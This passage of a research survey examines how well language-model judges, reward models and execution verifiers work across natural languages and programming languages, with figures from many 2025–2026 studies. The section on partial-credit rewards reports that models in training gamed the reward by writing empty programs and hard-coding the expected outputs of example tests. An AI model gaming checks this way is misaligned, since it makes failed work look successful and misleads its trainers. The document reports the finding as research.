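| GPT-5 Mini | 78.6 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.6 | 62.0 |
| InternVL 3.5 14B | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.2 | 40.1 |

Scores can fall below 50% partly because the test counts an unreadable verdict as wrong. Poorer translations also lower scores. The average accuracy of Qwen3-VL 32B fell from 68.8% to 64.4% when a weaker program translated the same items, and to 58.1% with an even weaker one. But GPT-5 lost only about a point in Kazakh on the best translations, so those translations kept most of the information a judge needs.

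Training on multilingual examples raised Qwen3-VL 8B's score by 14 points over its untrained version when both gave a verdict without reasons, and by 10 points over the untrained version with reasons. These are overall gains, so they do not show how much of the gap between languages closed.

### A shifted scoring scale

Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that reward models score text in lower-resource languages generously. Language-model judges, including leading models, do the same. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges' scores for identical content shifted by about half a point between languages.

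Comparisons with people show a similar pattern. An earlier study by Hada and colleagues, cited in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026), used 20,000 judgments from native speakers and found that uncalibrated judges scored too high. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared how judges and native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, rated the grammar of two models. The judges scored the better model about right (2.89, compared with the speakers' 2.94) but scored the worse one nearly a full point too high (2.13, compared with 1.16).

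However, Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite several studies in which judges gave lower scores to lower-resource languages. The choice of test answers may explain part of the conflict. If an uncertain judge moves all its grades towards the middle, good answers lose marks and bad ones gain them, so the judge will look harsh on a test of good answers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the half-point shift appeared on a test with equal numbers of better and worse answers.

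Asking a model to choose between two answers avoids the need for a scoring scale, but it can introduce other errors. In the Bashkir study, pairwise judging ranked the models in the opposite order to both direct scoring and the native speakers. The study warns against relying on pairwise judgments in lower-resource languages without controlling for answer length.

*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* proposes a correction that needs no human labels. It starts from a table of scores $s_{ij}$ that judge $i$ gave in language $j$, and estimates how far each judge departs from the others in each language:

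$$\beta_{ij} = s_{ij} - \bar{s}_{i} - \bar{s}_{j} + \bar{s}$$

Here $\bar{s}_i$ is the judge's average, $\bar{s}_j$ is the language's average and $\bar{s}$ is the average of the whole table. Suppose one judge gives 4.0 in English and 4.6 in Swahili, while another gives 4.2 and 4.0. The first judge's departure in Swahili is 4.6 − 4.3 − 4.3 + 4.2 = 0.2. Subtracting all four departures leaves 4.2 and 4.4 for the first judge and 4.0 and 4.2 for the second, so both judges' adjusted scores are 0.2 higher in Swahili than in English. The Swahili answers could be better, or both judges could score Swahili answers too high. The calculation cannot distinguish the two, so it cannot detect a bias that all the judges share, which is the most worrying kind.

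### Preference for one language over another

Some comparisons mix languages, for example when a system generates answers in several languages and keeps the best. Zhou, Luo and colleagues gave their judges a right answer in one language and a wrong one in another, and told them to ignore the language. A judge favours English if it is more accurate when the right answer is in English. Most judges favoured English when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus 14B usually favoured the other language.

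One possible cause is that models prefer text they find predictable. The preference correlated with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, but only at about −0.3 to −0.4. Language still helped explain M-Prometheus's choices after adjusting for perplexity, most of all in Yoruba.

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) found no general preference for English over Chinese. Four judges compared a good English answer with its own Chinese translation and could call a tie. They called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases and otherwise chose Chinese more often. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, picked the Chinese version 15.0% of the time and the English one 2.6%. This result is compatible with that of the first experiment, which forced a choice between different answers instead of allowing a tie between equivalent ones. A language preference may matter mainly when a judge has to choose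 and is unsure.

The main part of Yin's experiment tested whether translation changes a verdict when both answers are in the same language. It used 419 pairs of answers from LLMBar, a test of whether judges can tell which answer follows an instruction better. GPT-4.1 Mini translated each pair into Chinese and also into a natural mixture of Chinese and English. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. With the tie tests, this came to 13,408 judgments. The table gives accuracy with half credit for ties, and the share of verdicts that changed between English and Chinese (%):

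| Judge | English | Chinese | Mixed | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 14.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5 | 87.8 | 88.9 | 11.1 |

Across both kinds of translation, between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts changed. Some of this instability has causes other than language, since swapping the order of two English answers changed 13.6% of Claude Haiku's verdicts and 9.3% of DeepSeek's, nearly as many as translation did. The loss of accuracy is better evidence of a language effect. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the figures imply that about 10% of verdicts went from right to wrong in Chinese and about 4% went from wrong to right.

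Some of those losses could come from translation errors, especially if the translator corrected a mistake in the worse answer. Yin told the translator to preserve every mistake and ran an automatic check for suspicious changes. With the 19 flagged items dropped, between 9.1% and 13.8% of verdicts still changed. Chinese has plenty of training data, so these results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in Swahili.

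### Agreement across 25 languages

Fu and Liu ran the broadest early test of whether judges give the same verdict on the same content across languages. They used five parallel datasets covering reading comprehension, mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue. Each dataset had up to 20 languages, and together they covered 25. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B. Fu and Liu measured each judge's consistency with Fleiss' kappa, treating its verdicts in each language as those of a separate rater.

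They report an average kappa of about 0.3, but the individual values they list average lower, at 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Agreement with English was generally higher in European languages. In mathematics, one judge's agreement between Telugu and English was almost zero. Neither a larger model nor multilingual training reliably improved agreement. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on reading comprehension, but a more detailed rubric did not help.

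These kappas look worse than the judges' behaviour was, because every answer in the test was a correct reference answer. A good judge accepts nearly all of them, so the agreement expected by chance is very high and a few stray rejections pull kappa towards zero. The formula can be run backwards to recover how often two languages actually gave the same verdict:

| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Implied agreement |
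|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading comprehension | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 64.3% | 0.10 | 59% |

GPT-3.5 had a much lower kappa than GPT-4o here but gave the same verdict far more often. Llama's inconsistency in mathematics is real, since its 59% agreement is little more than the 54% expected by chance. The test also does not measure false acceptance, because it contains no wrong answers.

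*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) tested judges on multiple-choice questions in 23 languages, pairing each question once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. One of the judges, Jev, is a decision model, which outputs a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. GPT-6.1 cost 31 to 61 times as much as Jev, depending on the task.

| Judge | Accuracy | Same verdict as in English | Kappa |
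|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 96.1% | 97.8% | 0.95 |
| Jev | 89.6% | 93.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82.9% | 85.7% | 0.63 |

GPT-3.5's 96% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.92 with equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers, so the rise in kappa from 0.3 to 0.95 does not measure a year and a half of progress. However, GPT-6.1 is very consistent on a test that includes wrong answers.

In low-resource languages, 8.25% of Jev's verdicts changed from a correct rejection in English to a false acceptance, compared with 1.03% of GPT-6.1's. Half of the answers were wrong, so this affected about one wrong answer in six. At most 1.4% of Jev's verdicts changed from a false acceptance to a correct rejection, so its false-acceptance rate was at least 13 percentage points higher than in English. This matters for training, where a cheap judge is attractive because it has to score so many answers.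 Qwen's new errors, by contrast, were mostly false rejections. The label "low-resource" predicted little by itself, since Jev's verdicts matched its English ones 77.5% of the time in Yoruba but 96.8% in Albanian.

### Why agreement is not correctness

Suppose 100 medical answers, half of them right, exist in both English and Swahili, and a judge accepts any answer that sounds confident. It accepts 40 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and it accepts the same ones in both languages because translation preserves the tone. The kappa between its English and Swahili verdicts is 1, but its accuracy is 50% and its false-acceptance rate is 80%.

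A second judge is strong in medicine but weaker at reading Swahili. In English it accepts 48 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 96%. In Swahili it accepts 40 of those 48 right answers and 10 wrong ones, including the same 2, so its accuracy falls to 80%. Its verdicts differ between the two languages on 16 answers, which gives a kappa of only 0.68. The second judge is less consistent than the first but much more accurate in both languages.

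Liu and colleagues also tested their judges against the human ratings in MENLO. GPT-6.1 had a near-perfect kappa on multiple-choice questions, where it was far more consistent than Jev or Qwen, but this did not carry over to judging open-ended answers as people do. It matched the human preference in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 74.6% for Jev and 74.7% for Qwen. This small difference does not prove that GPT-6.1 is the worst of the three, because the scoring gave it half credit when swapping the two answers changed its choice.

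Low kappa across languages can reveal errors in a judge's verdicts without reference answers. For example, if a judge accepts an answer in English and rejects a faithful translation, at least one verdict is wrong. Showing that a judge is right still requires answers with known labels in the language concerned.

### How much depends on the judge and the prompt

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) covers 1.07 million scores from four judges, collected with nine prompting strategies in 27 languages, 18 of which have very little data. The strategies included asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving sample grades, assigning the judge an expert role and writing the instructions in the language of the answer. Most of the scored answers were human-written references, so differences in score mainly reflect how the judge was set up.

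The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. A value of 100% would mean that every score could be predicted from that factor alone. The translation column leaves out one dataset of machine translations because the translations themselves differed in quality between languages.

| Factor | All tasks | Translation | Summaries | Questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
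| Judge | 8.7% | 4.8% | 43.8% | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| Prompting strategy | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Combination of judge and strategy | 5.6% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.7% | 29.7% |
| Language | 4.3% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

The choice of judge explains about twice as much as language overall and far more on most tasks. But the 4.3% figure for language compares average scores pooled across the four judges. If one judge gives higher scores in Yoruba and another gives lower ones, the differences cancel out. The analysis did not include combinations of judge and language, so the figure probably understates how much language matters to a developer who uses a single judge.

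Writing the instructions in the language of the answer raised the average score given by Gemma 3 27B by 0.83 points and lowered the average given by Aya Expanse 32B by 0.32. Aya's score for Yoruba fell much further, by 2.16 points on a five-point scale. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated prompts, so bad wording may explain part of this. Even the direction of the language gap depended on the prompt. When English instructions told the judge not to penalise other languages, answers in low-resource languages scored 0.13 points higher than those in English, but with step-by-step reasoning they scored 0.21 points lower.

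A prompt that works for one judge may fail for another. Mehrabi and colleagues compared language-model judges' ratings of machine translations in African languages with human ratings. Among the prompting strategies reported in detail, instructions in the local language gave Gemma its highest rank correlation with the human ratings (0.46) and Aya its lowest (0.22). Step-by-step reasoning gave the smallest differences between languages, but on the English summaries used to test its agreement with people, it was not consistently the best strategy.

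### What researchers check in practice

Few researchers collect the evidence needed to choose a language-model judge for a particular language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* searched the titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, as it stood in November 2025. It found 650 papers that mention such judges. Of these, 49 also mentioned low-resource or multilingual settings, and 33 of those used a judge to evaluate outputs in such settings.

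Only 19 of the 33 papers included a lower-resource language, and such languages made up at least half of the languages in only 8. Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba were the only sub-Saharan African languages included, and no paper covered an indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific. GPT models served as judges in 26 papers, and 15 papers relied on a single family of models.

Twenty-three papers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one of their languages, but not always in all of them. One team built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese and checked it against people only in English. Eight papers made no such check, and three of those used judges for lower-resource languages. One of the three used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's language coverage.

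The search may have missed papers that name a particular language without using words like "multilingual", and it excluded work outside the archive. It still shows that published scores for lower-resource languages often come from judges that nobody has tested in those languages.

### Translating into English before judging

If a judge works best in English, an obvious fix is to translate answers into English before judging them. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared scores for answers in their original language with scores for English translations. The scores were similar for languages with a high or medium amount of data. For Zulu, the judge rated the translated answers as more supportive of limiting rights, and its verdicts were more extreme. Without human labels, the comparison cannot show which set of Zulu scores was more accurate.

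Mehrabi and colleagues had human ratings, and translating first did badly. Their prompt told the judge to translate the answer into English and then grade it. Averaged over three sets of human ratings, the rank correlation was 0.32, the lowest of the strategies tested, compared with 0.48 when the prompt assigned an expert role. On the African translations, all four judges did worse with the translation step (rank correlation with human ratings):

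| Judge | Expert role | Translate first |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.25 |

This was a hard test for the method because the judges had to rate the quality of a translation, and putting clumsy Swahili into English may hide the clumsiness. The judges also did their own translating, so their weak grasp of the language affected both the translating and the rating. A separate, stronger translator might do better on questions of fact.

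Even then, a translator that makes text sensible can hide the mistake the judge is meant to catch. If the policy writes six teaspoons of *chumvi* (salt) and half a teaspoon of *sukari* (sugar), the translator might swap the two to match the usual recipe. The judge would correctly approve the English recipe, but the mother would receive the dangerous Swahili one. A developer can test for this by planting known errors in Swahili answers and counting how many survive translation.

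### Voting

Voting helps when most voters are usually right and they make different mistakes. If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is correct 78% of the time, but this falls to 43% if each is right only 45% of the time.

*When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) tested having one judge assess the same answer in several languages and taking the majority verdict. The judge was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, and about half of the answers were wrong, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Voting raised accuracy by about one percentage point on tests of stories, reading and general knowledge. But it lowered accuracy from 58.6% to 49.0% on XCOPA, a test of cause and effect, and from 67.0% to 50.4% on Wino-X, which tests what a pronoun refers to. A majority can do worse than its average member only if many errors coincide, with most languages wrong on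 the same question.

Fu and Liu had earlier tried a vote among three different judges within each language. For yes-or-no verdicts, the vote was more consistent than the least consistent judge on four of five tasks, but more consistent than the most consistent judge on only two. They don't report the vote's accuracy, so it may have made the verdicts more consistent without making them more accurate.

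### A judge that reconsiders when languages disagree

Fu and Lu use disagreement between languages as a reason for the judge to think again. They call the method a self-evolving judge, although its parameters do not change. It works as follows:

1. The judge translates the question and answer into four other languages.
2. It assesses each version separately and gives a verdict with reasons.
3. A program calculates the share of language pairs with the same verdict. If three versions say "correct" and one says "incorrect", three of the six pairs agree, for a score of 0.5.
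4. If the score is below 0.8, which with four versions means anything short of unanimity, the earlier verdicts and reasons go into the prompt and the judge tries again, for up to three rounds.

The method improved both accuracy and kappa on these five tests:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 58.6% | 63.4% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
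| Wino-X (pronouns) | 67.0% | 72.9% | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.5% | 78.8% | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Belebele (reading) | 62.5% | 63.9% | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| MMLU-ProX (general knowledge) | 56.2% | 60.3% | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Some of the gain comes from having the judge reconsider its verdicts. Accuracy rose by about 1 to 2 points when the judge reviewed them in the original language alone. The full method scored 0.5 to 4.2 points higher than that, which is the best estimate of what the other languages add. On XCOPA, the improvements were larger in languages with little or moderate amounts of data.

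Fu and Lu also argue that languages contain complementary information, because the chance that at least one version yields the right verdict rises quickly as they add languages. This is weak evidence for yes-or-no questions, because a judge that tossed a coin in each of four languages would be right at least once 94% of the time. The accuracy gains in the table are more convincing.

Stronger judges benefited too. On XCOPA, GPT-4.1 rose from 82.8% to 85.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 85.5% to 88.6%. Their kappa values are harder to interpret. On XStoryCloze, GPT-4.1 started with an accuracy of 94.6% but a reported kappa of only 0.29. If half the answers were wrong and each kept its label in translation, a judge that accurate would have to give the same verdicts across languages often enough for a kappa above 0.7. The reported kappa may instead measure agreement on whether each verdict was right,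 in which case it can't be compared with GPT-6.1's 0.95.

Each judgment takes several translations and up to three extra rounds, so using this method in training would take a lot of compute. On XCOPA, accuracy peaked after the third round and then fell, while agreement between languages continued to rise.

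## Checking code in less common programming languages

A supervisor can check code by running it, but cannot check medical advice this way. A verifier that runs the code does not need to have learned the programming language, whereas a judge or reward model has to read the code and estimate whether it works.

### Writing code and checking it

Models write worse code in less common programming languages. Giagnorio and colleagues translated 227 hard programming tasks into nine languages and gave four models one attempt at each task. Depending on the model and language, the models solved 59% to 89% of the tasks in Python and Java, and 27% to 84% in five low-resource languages such as Lua and Racket. They solved 0% to 1% in Gleam and MoonBit, which are so new that the models had seen almost no code in them.

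Even a little data helps. Further training on public Gleam and MoonBit code raised success on these tasks to about 15%. This worked on base models, which continue text but are poor at following instructions. Giagnorio and colleagues restored that ability by adding the difference between the parameters of the original instruction-following model and those of its base model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base, further trained}} + (\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

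Success then rose above 25%.

These figures describe the models that write the code, not how well that code is checked. The two can differ greatly, as they do for FORM, a language particle physicists use to manipulate very long formulas. *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) reports that when large general models were given 100 FORM tasks without documentation, none of the programs they wrote would run. The models knew almost nothing about the language, but the software that runs FORM detected every failure.

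A check is still less useful when a model writes code poorly, because a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong. This may matter less at first in a language the model doesn't know well, because many of its wrong programs do not run at all.

### How an execution check works

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, built a verifier that can check programs in almost any language. It works as follows:

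1. The verifier extracts the program from the policy's answer.
2. It saves the program in a container, an isolated environment that limits memory, processor use and access to files.
3. If the language requires it, a compiler translates the program into a form that the machine can run.
4. The verifier runs the program on each test input and stops it if it takes too long or prints more than 5 megabytes.
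5. It compares the printed output with the expected output. The reward is 1 if every test matches and 0 otherwise.

The limits are necessary because one training run can involve 150,000 programs, most of them faulty. Some never finish, and others print gigabytes of text.

Tests usually tie a verifier to one language. A typical Python test calls a function by name and checks that `is_not_prime(10)` returns `True`. To use that test in Fortran, someone has to translate the call and the data types. An older benchmark, MultiPL-E, needs a translation program of about 500 lines for each language.

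Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues avoid this by having a language model rewrite each task as a complete program that reads and prints text. The test becomes "given 10, print True", which works unchanged in Fortran, R or OCaml. A new language needs only a short configuration file. The R file contains a command to install the software, a file name, a command to run the program and some advice for the model being trained on how to read input. Adding OCaml and Fortran took about an hour each.

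They used this verifier to train a separate copy of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, for each of five languages. The table shows the share of programming-contest problems solved on the first attempt, with a larger untrained model for comparison (%):

| Language | Qwen3 4B before | Qwen3 4B after | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11 | 23 | 22 |
| Julia | 10 | 22 | 26 |
| R | 10 | 15 | 17 |
| OCaml | 1 | 7 | 2 |
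| Fortran | 0 | 15 | 1 |

On the Fortran training problems, the original model wrote a correct program only 0.09% of the time, yet this was enough for training to begin. Two smaller models did not improve, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them to earn rewards often enough.

Training on a stronger model's solutions worked less well. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained the same small model on 1,987 Fortran solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, and it solved at most 3% of the problems, while Claude solved 12%. An execution check can therefore be especially useful in a language where no available model writes solutions good enough to train on.

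### What running a program misses

A program can pass its tests and still be wrong. For example, a program meant to find the largest number in a list might start with zero as the largest value so far. It would correctly print 8 for the list 3, 8, 5, but for −3, −8, −5 it would print 0 instead of −3. If every test uses positive numbers, the verifier accepts the program, whatever language it is written in. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security in AI coding tools, reports that apparent improvements in code generation often collapse when researchers add tests for unusual inputs.

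A lack of data can still weaken an execution check, because good tests are harder for people or models to write in a rare language. When Giagnorio and colleagues used ChatGPT to translate tests into Gleam and MoonBit, the drafts needed major manual repairs because the model lacked knowledge of the languages. Even the word "array" caused trouble, since what Python calls a list is an array in MoonBit. The creator of Gleam later reviewed 50 of the finished translations and found no major problems.

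The shared tests in *Agnostics* reduce this problem, but they only suit tasks with one correct printed answer. They can't check a program that draws a chart or has several acceptable outputs. Rewriting a task can also introduce mistakes, which would affect every language that uses the test.

Rewarding partial success creates further errors. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried partly rewarding programs that ran without crashing but printed the wrong output, and programs that passed only the example tests shown in the task. Models were very likely to exploit both rewards. Some wrote empty programs, which never crash, and others copied the expected outputs of the example tests into their code. The researchers' final version gave no partial credit.

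Programs that a model writes in FORM may run much more often than they are correct. Chargeishvili trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 4,633 examples and used the FORM software to check the programs among them. On the 100 open-ended tasks, 83% of the model's programs ran. On the 89 tasks where the output could be compared with a reference, 16 programs (18%) matched. At least 72 programs must have run on those 89 tasks, so at least 56 ran but printed output that differed from the reference.

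Some of those 56 may have been acceptable, because many of the instructions were vague. On 664 tasks with precise instructions, the same model matched the expected output 97.7% of the time. Still, a verifier that checked only whether a program runs would have accepted all 56.

A lot of real code cannot run by itself because it needs other files, a database or a particular version of a library. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) points out that code without outside dependencies is very rare, and that test-based rewards exclude most code in Rust, Go and Swift, whose compilers work on whole modules rather than separate files. These languages are popular, so how much of a language's code can be checked by running it does not depend only on how much code is available.

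Developers also learn little about speed or security from ordinary tests. A developer can time a program, but the timings vary from run to run unless the machine is tightly controlled. A test that only looks up customers on a web page can pass even if the page also lets an attacker read the whole customer database. Static analysers search code for known dangerous patterns, but they miss flaws that depend on other files or on what happens while the program runs.

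Running a program does not check its comments, the notes that programmers write in ordinary language to explain their code, so a program can pass all its tests even if a comment describes it wrongly. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, examined 12,500 comments that five models wrote in English, Dutch, Greek, Polish and Chinese. Language errors were up to 15.1 times as frequent outside English. Models used as judges matched human judgments more closely than other automatic measures did, but they still missed important errors of language and meaning.

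### Judging code without running it

A supervisor that reads code can assess programs that cannot run, but it has to work out what they would do. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2025), in *SURGE*, tested this ability directly by asking 21 models to predict the output of programs. One part of the test has 150 problems in seven languages. The table shows the share of exactly correct predictions when the models reasoned step by step (%):

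| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Julia | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96 | 91 | 69 | 78 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88 | 82 | 69 | 72 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 68 | 77 | 72 | 65 |

All three models did best in Python, but their scores in the other languages did not follow the amount of code available. Julia has far less code available than Java, yet Claude and DeepSeek did slightly better in Julia. Lyu and colleagues say Rust is especially difficult because of its strict memory rules, though DeepSeek did well in it. Each language has only about 20 problems, so one answer changes a score by 4 or 5 points.

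The differences were larger for programs with bugs, where the models had to predict the error message. Claude scored 62 out of 100 in Python, 21 in Java and 17 in C++. The score measures how many words the predicted and actual messages share, so part of the gap may come from the wording of C++ messages rather than from a failure to detect the bug.

Long computations were a problem in general, and even the best models almost never predicted the output of a program that took more than a second to run. A computer can carry out billions of steps in that time, far more than a model can trace in writing.

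*SURGE* also includes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check each step. Some small models scored higher on these proofs than much stronger ones. Lyu and colleagues found that the strong models often judged correct proofs to be wrong, while small models tended to accept every proof. Accepting every proof earned a respectable score because half of them were correct, but a supervisor that did this would have a false-acceptance rate of 100%.

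*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on a task they perform in practice, choosing the better of two answers. Each of its 5,352 pairs contains one right and one wrong answer to a contest problem, a repair task or a request for a test. The right answer was determined by running the code or checking against a known answer. The best of 26 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 82% of the time. Several judges without extended reasoning scored below 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

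Swapping the order of the two answers changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Scoring each answer separately avoids this problem, but the two scores were then equal in about half of the cases. Jiang and colleagues did not break down the results by programming language. The models in both *CodeJudgeBench* and *SURGE* are more than a year old, so current judges probably do better.

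### Reward models in eight languages

Themis, from May 2026, gives the broadest comparison of code reward models across languages. Its test has about 8,900 pairs of programs in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Each pair tests correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. Some pairs come from older datasets, and others come from changes to public GitHub projects. For these changes, the later version counts as better if the project accepted the change and several language models agreed on its purpose.

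Most reward models were much better at recognising correct code than at recognising fast or secure code (pairwise accuracy, %):

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| Nemotron 70B | 88.8 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| AceCodeRM 32B | 73.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 |
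| Themis-RM 8B | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |

AceCodeRM was built for code, but its choices on security were no better than chance. Paul and colleagues trained Themis-RM, a family of reward models, on more than 350,000 pairs covering all five criteria. A version trained only on correctness scored 90.3% on correctness, 75.6% on security and 58.8% on speed, so training on correctness helped only a little with judging speed.

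Part of Themis-RM's lead may come from training on data similar to the test data. Paul and colleagues collected many of its training pairs from GitHub changes using the same process as for the test, although they used different projects and earlier dates.

Differences between languages were modest for most reward models. Athene, for example, scored between 76.6% and 86.4% in the languages below. But the test's mix of criteria varies by language. Three quarters of the Go pairs are about correctness, the easiest criterion, compared with 40% of the Python pairs. C# has only 188 pairs, 42 of them about correctness.

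A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose Athene's accuracy on each criterion were the same in every language. Its overall accuracy would still vary, because the mix of criteria varies. The last column shows the accuracy that this would produce:

| Language | Pairs | Share on correctness | Athene's accuracy | Expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 726 | 76% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
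| Java | 1,467 | 62% | 85.5% | 83.2% |
| JavaScript | 1,084 | 51% | 83.3% | 81.8% |
| C++ | 1,471 | 61% | 78.9% | 80.4% |
| Python | 2,566 | 40% | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| C# | 188 | 22% | 76.6% | 77.9% |

The mix of criteria accounts for most of the variation. Athene looks 8 points worse in Python than in Go mainly because the Python pairs include far more questions about speed. Its performance may really differ by only a few points between these languages, and the C# figure is uncertain by about 6 points either way because the sample is small.

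These results do not cover low-resource languages. Paul and colleagues class all eight languages as high- or medium-resource, so similar scores in Ruby and Java are weak evidence about scores in Racket or Fortran.

### Training on one language or on eight

Paul and colleagues also ran the cleanest available test of how training data affects a code reward model. They trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 pairs each and changed only which languages the pairs came from. Pairwise accuracy was as follows (%):

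| Training pairs | Python | JavaScript | Java | Go | C | C++ | C# |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python only | 86.0 | 83.4 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 69.5 |
| Java only | 81.4 | 82.1 | 87.9 | 75.4 | 80.3 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| All eight languages | 85.2 | 83.6 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 84.6 | 83.6 | 82.9 |

The model trained only on Python was about 16 points less accurate in C++ and C# than in Python. Training on pairs from all eight languages shrank the gap to about 2 points. The share of C++ pairs that the model got wrong fell from 30% to 16%, while accuracy in Python dropped by less than a point. Paul and colleagues describe the differences between languages as small in all these versions, but their figures for the Python-only model contradict this.

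This improvement came with a change in the range of languages in the training data. The amount of data cannot explain it, since every version had 50,000 pairs, and neither can the uneven mix of criteria, because each column compares models on the same test pairs.

How well training carries over seems to depend heavily on how similar the languages are. Python, JavaScript and Ruby do not require programmers to declare each variable's data type, whereas Java, Go, C, C++ and C# generally fix these types before the program runs. Training on Python carried over well to JavaScript and Ruby but poorly to the other five. Training on Java carried over better to C, C++ and C#, though not much better to Go. Java is among the most common languages on GitHub, but the Python-trained model scored only 73.5% in it, so plenty of code in a language does not make a reward model accurate there if all its preference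 data are in another language.

Hong and colleagues found something similar in natural languages, where a reward model trained on English preferences was about 20 points less accurate in Chinese. The loss could be larger in a low-resource programming language, because the underlying model was trained on much less code in it. The remedy would also be harder to apply, since a language with few public projects has few accepted changes to build preference pairs from.

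### Finding security flaws

A vulnerability detector reads a piece of code and labels it vulnerable or safe. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (Shu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,026 functions (small units of a program) in seven programming languages. The examples came from repairs of real security flaws. A function counted as vulnerable before its repair and safe after it, so the two versions could differ by a single line.

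Without special training, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. Shu and colleagues then trained it on about 16,000 labelled functions and put three similar examples in each prompt. Accuracy rose to 72%, the best result of any model in the study, but varied considerably by language:

| Language | Accuracy | Functions tested | Functions used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
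| Go | 0.81 | 292 | 2,323 |
| C++ | 0.79 | 181 | 1,432 |
| C | 0.76 | 307 | 2,444 |
| C# | 0.73 | 44 | 341 |
| Java | 0.72 | 325 | 2,587 |
| JavaScript | 0.66 | 548 | 4,374 |
| Python | 0.66 | 329 | 2,625 |

The gap of about 15 points between Go and Python is too large to be sampling error. The amount of labelled data does not explain it, since JavaScript had the most training examples but nearly the lowest accuracy. The kinds of flaw common in each language may matter more. C and C++ programs often misuse memory, which can be visible within one function. Python flaws more often involve the purpose of the program or unsafe input from users, and a detector may need to see other parts of the program to recognise them. Shu and colleagues describe this difference but did not test whether it causes the gap.

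Across all seven languages, the trained GPT-4o labelled 33% of vulnerable functions safe, which would be its false-acceptance rate as a supervisor. It also labelled 23% of safe functions vulnerable. CodeT5P, a smaller model built for code, missed only 5% of the vulnerable functions but wrongly flagged 75% of the safe ones.

The languages ranked differently when the models had to identify the vulnerable lines. GPT-4o did best in JavaScript, with an F1 score of 0.78, and worst in C#, with 0.43. F1 combines the share of flagged lines that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable lines that the model finds. The C# figure comes from only 13 functions and could change a lot with a larger sample.

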